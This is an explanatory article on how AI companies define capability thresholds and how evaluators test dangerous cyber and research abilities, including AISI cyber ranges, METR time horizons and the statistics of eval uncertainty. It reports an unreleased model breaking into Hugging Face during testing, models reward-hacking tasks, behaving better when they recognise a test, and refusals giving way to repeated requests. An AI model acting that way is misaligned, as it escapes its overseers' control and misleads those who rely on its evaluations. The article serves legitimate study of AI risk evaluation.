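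Risk thresholds are the most direct kind of threshold because they limit the risk of harm itself. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but there is no such record for frontier AI.

Meta's outcome thresholds fall in between. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it, and tests whether the model would "uniquely" enable one of those scenarios. The flaw-finding model would not meet the threshold if attackers could shut down a hospital network just as well with existing tools.

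Most companies have chosen capability thresholds. The Forum calls them an effective compromise because capabilities are more closely related to danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

### Two thresholds in sequence

A capability threshold usually doesn't settle whether a company may release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that companies apply one after the other. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company added no further safeguards. A model that crosses it must then meet an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which concerns the risk that remains after safeguards are added.

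Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model sets its first threshold at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If the model can't do this, it goes through the ordinary release process. If it can, the developer has to show that refusals, identity checks and monitoring would keep attackers from using the skill. If the developer can't show this, it restricts the model or doesn't release it.

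The Forum favors this "if-then" arrangement because companies don't have to pay for safeguards against abilities that no model has yet, but they know which safeguards they must build when a model gets close to having those abilities.

Much of the judgement happens in the second step, where the wording is loose. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". None of these phrases includes a number, so a company could apply its first threshold strictly and its second leniently without breaking its own rules.

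### The parts of a capability threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The High threshold for biology and chemistry is a good example to analyze because it has all the usual components.

| Part | In OpenAI's High threshold |
|---|---|
| Domain | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Actor helped | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
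| Level of help | "Meaningful" assistance beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give |
| Outcome | The novice can create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Required safeguard | Protections that sufficiently minimise the risk, before the company releases the model |

Changing any part of the definition changes the threshold. If the actor were a trained virologist, a model would have to be far more capable to help, so it would cross the threshold later. If the baseline were the tools of 2026 rather than 2021, a model that only repeated information available from other models would not count as helping. "Meaningful" is the least definite part. Two evaluators could see the same novices succeed 10% more often with the model's help and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

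OpenAI's framework sets the severity of the outcome mostly in its general definition of severe harm, rather than in the threshold itself. The bar is high, since economic damage counts only if it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum puts large-scale economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than a thousand people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic by the British definition but would fall short of OpenAI's.

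Not every threshold has all five parts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a post about the company's model Astra, explains the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level finds previously unknown flaws and works out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without human direction. The definition doesn't mention a novice or expert because the model does the work that would have required one.

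The threshold also depends on how well protected the targets are. Many hospitals run outdated software and are not well protected, so a model could be good enough to break into most of them and still be well below Critical.

### Similar words at different companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for weapons and for AI research. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework of April 2025, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025. Anthropic has since changed its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and its August 2026 Risk Report lists the changes.

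| Company and level | Weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Does as much for every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish without people | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
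| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2: significantly helps stronger groups, such as teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond past catastrophes like COVID-19 | Fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates, or can replace any Google team that works on improving AI at about the same cost |

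OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern beginners and weapons that already exist. But OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it and requires the potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a beginner make a small amount of a known poison could plausibly cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

The upper levels differ more. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by making a known, regulated agent without human help, even though people often describe both levels as being about "novel" weapons. CB-2 depends mainly on the size of the catastrophe.

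Google DeepMind's capability threshold for weapons refers to expected harm, a term from risk analysis. Read literally, it requires evaluators to consider how many relevant actors exist and how often they would succeed, so it is partly a risk threshold.

The most important difference between the criteria in the AI research column is how early anyone can tell that a model meets them. Google DeepMind's first criterion requires that the model has already sped up progress, and one of OpenAI's requires a speed-up that has lasted for months. By the time a company can confirm either, it has been relying on the model for a while. OpenAI's other criterion, the superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier notice. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that the framework offers no benchmark or method for recognising one. That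 seems right, because without a test, people will probably recognise the superhuman scientist by its effects on progress, no earlier than they could confirm the speed-up.

Companies use the word "critical" differently. OpenAI uses it for the higher of its two capability levels. Google DeepMind uses it for all its levels, including the lowest, and Amazon also calls its capability thresholds "critical". Meta rates the risk of a proposed form of release as Moderate, High or Critical. It could therefore give the same model a lower rating for closed deployment than for an open release of the weights, whereas OpenAI's rating would stay the same.

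Companies also compare their models with different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy as of mid-2025 was to measure a model's danger, before safeguards, against a 2023 baseline. Meta asks whether a model allows something that no existing tool allows, including other companies' frontier models. If another company has already released a model that can plan an attack on a hospital, a second model with that skill may still count as dangerous under Anthropic's policy but not as adding anything new under Meta's.

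### Early-warning alerts

Models can improve a lot between rounds of testing, so a company that acts only after a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold may act too late. Google DeepMind therefore runs "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" set below the Critical Capability Level. The alert is meant to go off when a model might reach that level before the next round of testing.

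For example, suppose that a score of 80 on a set of hacking tasks corresponds to the Critical Capability Level, and that scores have never risen by more than 15 points between rounds. The company would then set its alert at 65. A model that scores 70 would trigger the alert but still be below the Critical Capability Level. The company would respond by examining the model more closely and preparing safeguards.

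When a company announces that a model has reached the alert threshold, it means the company can no longer be confident that the model will stay below the dangerous capability level until the next test. The model may not have the dangerous capability.

The buffer also works only if past progress predicts future progress. If the next model gains 25 points instead of 15, the score can go from 60, which triggers no alert, to 85 in one step. Testing more often or widening the buffer helps, but a wider buffer also causes more false alarms.

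### A stand-in for risk

The main objection to capability thresholds is that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on attackers, access and defences. Any of these can change after release while the model stays the same. If hospitals stop updating their software, the risk to patients rises, but no capability threshold will trigger a response.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this criticism. It calls capability an indirect proxy for risk and warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release. It defends the thresholds on practical grounds, since a developer can test a model's capabilities before outsiders have access but can only guess at attackers' plans and the state of every hospital's backups.

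Another advantage of capability thresholds is that a low score on a good test rules out one route to harm without any information about the outside world. For example, a model that cannot find software flaws won't help anyone find them, however many attackers use it. A high score is much less informative, because the risk still depends on conditions outside the model. The two-step arrangement therefore works well if companies use the first threshold to clear weak models and assess the full risk only for strong ones.

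That argument relies on companies not underestimating their models, but OpenAI underestimated one in 2026. During testing, the unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The harm occurred before release, so a test before release was not necessarily early enough.

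OpenAI has since tied some safeguards to earlier stages. It now requires monitoring of every token a model produces during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. This monitoring takes about 20% more computing. The requirement is a capability threshold too, but it is defined by an existing model instead of a description of harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

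These stages partly address the objection, since each review covers the model's access as well as its skill. But they apply only to what OpenAI controls, which includes a training cluster's internet connection but not a hospital's software updates.

### How the thresholds have moved

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company scored each model before and after mitigation, and could release it only if the score after mitigation was Medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI kept the names High and Critical but used them for levels of capability, and judged safeguards separately. It can now release a model with High capability if it considers the safeguards sufficient. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development.

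"High" therefore meant different things in the two versions. OpenAI could not release a model rated "High" in 2024, but millions of people can use one with that rating in 2026. Comparing the ratings directly can suggest that the company became more lenient, which isn't necessarily true because the older system also allowed safeguards to lower a model's score.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, also criticized it for removing "unknown unknowns" as an explicit concern. The earlier framework had a separate category for dangers that nobody had yet identified. In the commentary's reading, OpenAI would now wait for such a danger to become known and then revise the framework.

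Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum says OpenAI must confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had a similar clause at the time, and Google wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted them too. So in 2025 the "then" part of an if-then commitment could depend on what competitors did.

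Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This changed what a threshold triggers more than where it lies, and a company can weaken a threshold considerably this way without changing its wording.

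OpenAI announced its next rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by the end of November. It used the April 2025 version when it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. In November it described new practices, including safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so its procedures have changed before the framework that is supposed to govern them.

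A company that rewrites its thresholds just as its models approach them invites suspicion, though it may have innocent reasons, because people learn most about a threshold when a model comes close to it. OpenAI applied the old wording to Astra before replacing it, as a sceptic would want. Anthropic, however, removed its pledge to pause before the pledge had required a pause.

### Perplexity as a common threshold

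Each company writes and revises its own thresholds, so outsiders can't easily compare them. OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds partly on a single number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the technical argument on 22 November 2026, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned it into a policy proposal on 30 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *p_N* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed, then

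log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Say a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

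OpenAI measures this on data it keeps out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that the data come from the company's internal code. The log-perplexities below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexities are calculated from them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

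| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects major new abilities |

Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that they could manage models at that level. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but it does not say what the first threshold should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence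 Metric* cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's version also did not specify what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements from more efficient training, even when compute stays the same or falls. A developer can also measure perplexity during training, without building a separate test for every dangerous skill.

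The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason at length and use tools. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

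Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total error of 900 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900 longer tokens, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the figure, suggested that companies may need to measure error per byte of text, which removes the effect of different token lengths. They would still need a common set of test data that no developer had trained on.

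Even a perfectly comparable perplexity number would measure risk less directly than a capability threshold does, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and OpenAI doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it. This uncertainty is also the best argument for the proposal. A company can set a capability threshold only for a danger it has already thought of, whereas a limit on perplexity would make developers stop and check before they reached abilities nobody had anticipated.

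## How dangerous capabilities are tested

Evaluators run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They give the model tasks and try to measure its best performance rather than its typical performance.

### From a threat to a score

In the hospital case, evaluators would start from the risk model and choose a bottleneck, meaning a step where an attacker is likely to need help. They might pick the stage after the break-in, when the attacker controls one office computer and tries to reach the server that holds patient records.

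Evaluators can't test a model's hacking ability on a real hospital's network, so they build a small network with known weaknesses and hide a "flag", a string of characters that the model could hardly guess, on the server. The model passes if it reports the flag. A program can score these capture-the-flag tasks automatically. But automatic scoring requires a clear goal and a result that a program can check, and real work often has neither. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

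Some tasks turn out to be faulty. When METR (2026) revised its task set, it changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or scoring errors. It did the same with tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could get a passing score without doing the work.

The next step is elicitation. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, such as a command line, and returns the result of each action. METR chooses a scaffold and corrects spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set to avoid tuning its setup to the tasks that determine the result.

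Evaluators also have to decide how much computing the model may use, usually measured in tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) tests three simple techniques: raising the token limit, replacing the older parts of long sessions with summaries so that the model doesn't run out of room, and letting the model submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million improved scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, a similar increase made almost no difference.

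On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when the evaluators told it whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they didn't. Whether to give this feedback depends on the threat. Someone breaking into a network finds out immediately whether a password works, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may not learn for weeks that it was wrong. The token limit should also fit the threat. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high limits indicate what well-resourced actors could do, and results at low limits indicate what people with fewer resources could do.

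The evaluators then score each attempt as pass or fail, or give credit for partial progress. Programs can check flags and code, but a person or another language model has to grade written answers. METR also searches the records of each attempt for reward hacks, and several people review suspicious attempts before METR decides the final score.

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were, so evaluators compare the model with people. One way is to sort tasks by the experience they require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses 70 tasks at four levels. The lowest is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest is for experts with ten or more years of experience. Another way is to time people doing the same tasks.

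### What each format can show

Capture-the-flag tasks are one of four main test formats. Evaluators choose among them based on what they need to know and how much they can spend.

| Format | What the evaluators do | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask questions with known answers | The model has the knowledge | Whether anyone could act on it |
| Expert red-teaming | Let specialists probe the model freely and judge its help | The model can give advice that a specialist finds useful | Whether other specialists would agree |
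| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal in a simulated environment | The model can carry out the step itself | Whether it could do so against real defences |
| Task-length measure | Run the model on many tasks that people have also done | How long a task the model can usually complete | Which tasks of that length it would fail |

Question sets take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. A model that doesn't know the basics of network security, even with good elicitation, is unlikely to guide anyone through an attack. But a model that answers the questions correctly may still be unable to apply that knowledge to a real network.

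Red-teamers can follow up on a strange answer, or notice that a plan would fail for a reason no answer key mentions. They can also find dangers that the designers of a fixed test never considered. But two specialists may ask different questions and apply different standards, which makes it hard to compare this year's model with last year's. AISI began its cyber testing in 2023 by probing models through chat, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks and later to simulated attacks as models improved.

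Agent tasks are the tests that come closest to the actual harm, but a short task still tests a single skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. A real attack takes dozens of steps. If an attack had ten steps and the model had one try at each, with a 73% chance of success, it would complete the whole attack only about 4% of the time. An agent that can retry failed steps would do much better, so evaluators have to test whole attacks as well as individual steps.

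### How METR constructs a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced the best-known task-length measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's set has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work with much the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person took two hours and another eight, the task would count as four hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

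The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its own modelling choices, the chance of success at a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon:

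80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. With a slope of 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be four hours, but its 80% horizon would shrink from one hour to 15 minutes. The 50% horizon, which is the usual headline figure, therefore doesn't show how reliable a model is on short tasks.

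A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, and models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. The human times come from people new to the work, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone already familiar with the work would probably be quicker.

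Fitting a single smooth curve to all the tasks can produce odd results. METR altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted online, gives an example from the original results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

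These quirks matter less for tracking progress across many models than for judging a particular danger. If the hard step in an attack takes an expert four hours, evaluators can't tell from a model's four-hour horizon whether it can do that step. They need a task built around the attack.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI built a task called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network. The practice network, known as a cyber range, has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI counts how many steps the model completes.

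| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It completed 22 steps on average in the April tests, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May figures. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. Anthropic had continued to develop Mythos Preview, so the results cover two versions. AISI observes that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

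Counting the steps a model completes gives more information than pass or fail because it shows where the model gets stuck, though not why. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Failing a range also doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the skills the range focuses on. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was no evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

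Even a 30% success rate can be alarming, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success 97% of the time. On a defended network, however, the first failed attempt might alert staff, who could then shut the intruder out.

AISI says its ranges, including "The Last Ones", are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once it has access, but that these tests can't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

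The range has no active defenders, which limits what it can show about capability thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, concerns attacks on well-defended systems, so completing the attack in all ten attempts wouldn't establish that a model had reached it. The results are more worrying for a hospital with outdated software and nobody watching the network at the weekend, although a real hospital has far more than the range's 20 machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders. This would also test how well models evade detection, a skill that Rodriguez and colleagues found neglected.

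### Capability, propensity and safeguards

In these tests, AISI directed the model to attack, which is the right way to test a capability. Evaluators who want to measure propensity or test safeguards need a different setup, even on the same simulated network.

To test the capability of a model that finds software flaws, evaluators remove anything that might stop it from trying to attack, then tell it to break into a hospital's network. To test its safeguards, they leave the refusals, filters and account checks in place and measure how much effort it takes to get past them. To test its propensity to attack, they give it a job that doesn't call for an attack. For example, they might ask it to check a company's network, leave a connection to the hospital open, and count how often the model enters the hospital's network.

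Evaluators can easily mistake a refusal for an inability. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests to attack a simulated hospital and carries out the other five perfectly, counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 5%, even though the model succeeded every time it tried. The 95% refusal rate is evidence only of how the safeguard handles requests worded in that way.

AISI encountered a mild form of this problem in 2026 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model occasionally refused capture-the-flag and similar tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI repeated the requests, and the model did the tasks after a few attempts. If the evaluators had stopped at the first refusal, they would have underestimated the model's skill and missed how weak the safeguard was.

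A capability test with the safeguards removed can show that a model is able to give dangerous help, but not how likely an ordinary customer is to get that help.

Propensity tests are harder to interpret without an accompanying capability test. If a model never enters a hospital's network, it may have stayed out because entering wasn't part of its task, or it may have tried and failed. Evaluators can tell these apart by looking at what the model attempted and by checking whether it can get in when told to. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, which affects propensity tests in particular.

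### When models pass every task

Low scores on a good capability test can help show that a model is below a risk threshold. The test stops being useful for this when models pass all or nearly all of its tasks, which evaluators call saturation. Suppose a threshold corresponds to attacks that take an expert 40 hours, and the longest task in the test takes four. A model that fails the four-hour tasks is probably well below the threshold, but if it passes them all, the test can't show whether its limit is just above four hours or far beyond 40.

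AISI has reached this point with its narrow cyber tasks, the shorter ones that test separate skills. Only six of them take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

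AISI also estimates time horizons from these tasks, but without the token limit it can no longer do so for the newest models. The calculation finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at every task, a longer horizon always fits the results better, and no finite estimate is best. AISI keeps the token limit so that models from different years can be compared. This is sensible for measuring a trend, but AISI acknowledges that scores under the limit understate what the models can do. A developer shouldn't use such a score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

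METR has the same difficulty. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated". It also warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Tests can saturate between one model and the next. METR's set includes several public tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, scored between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR cites the Opus 4.6 model card, Anthropic's report on its own tests, as further evidence that the model is particularly good at this kind of work. Evaluators could have used those four tasks in November 2025 to argue that a model was still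 limited at AI research, but they could no longer do so by February 2026.

Passing every task doesn't prove that a model is over a threshold if the tasks were easier than the threshold. Evaluators need harder tasks, and AISI is building cyber ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. Longer tasks also need new human completion times for comparison. These are slow to collect because timing one expert on a 100-hour task takes 100 hours, and the expert may fail. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks, and has only a few times for the six longest.

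## How uncertain an evaluation result is

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. Anyone deciding whether to release the newer version will want to know if it is really twice as good at breaking into networks, and there are three reasons to be unsure.

| Source of doubt | Example | Do more runs of the same test help? |
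|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model happens to pick a good route through the network on one attempt and a bad one on the next | Yes |
| Ignorance of the model's true ability | With better tools, the model would have succeeded more often | No |
| Doubt about the test | Staff watch the real network, but nobody watches the simulated one | No |

The error bars that evaluators publish usually cover only chance. A result can therefore have a narrow error bar and still be badly wrong.

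### The interval around a success rate

An agent's test score depends partly on chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, randomness in the model's choice of words, tool errors and delays in the environment as sources of variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect using 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass through the tasks they used, so an announced improvement of two or three points may be noise. The variation persisted even when they set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness in its word choice, to zero.

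If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the standard error is 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. If evaluators repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true success rate.

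This works because averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but ten results may be too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down when a model fails every attempt, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and the interval has no width.

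Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, it is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The difference is largest for the model that never completed the attack.

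| Model | Complete attacks | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |

The Wilson intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%. Any true rate in that range is compatible with both results, so these attempts alone don't establish that the newer version is better.

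Overlapping intervals don't establish that the versions are equally good either, though they are often misread that way. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates. A method based on the Wilson intervals gives a range from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better for the newer version. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives a probability of about 90% that the newer version is better. That is decent evidence of an improvement but very weak evidence that the success rate doubled.

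Evaluators can calculate beforehand how many attempts they need. If two versions had true rates of 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 8 billion tokens, which helps explain why evaluators often run only ten attempts.

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting two figures alongside the success rate on a single attempt: the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. For a model with a 30% success rate and three attempts, these are 66% and 3%. The first may be more useful than the single-attempt rate for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the second for judging whether a hospital can rely on the model to repair its systems.

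### When nothing goes wrong

Evaluators who test propensity or safeguards hope to see no bad events. Suppose they give the flaw-finding model 300 routine jobs, each with an open connection to a hospital's network, and it never enters the network. The observed intrusion rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

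(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* when *r* is small. Under this rule, 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, and evaluators would need 3,000 clean runs for a bound of 0.1%.

A bound of 1% may not be reassuring. If customers gave the model a million such jobs a day, there could still be up to 10,000 intrusions a day.

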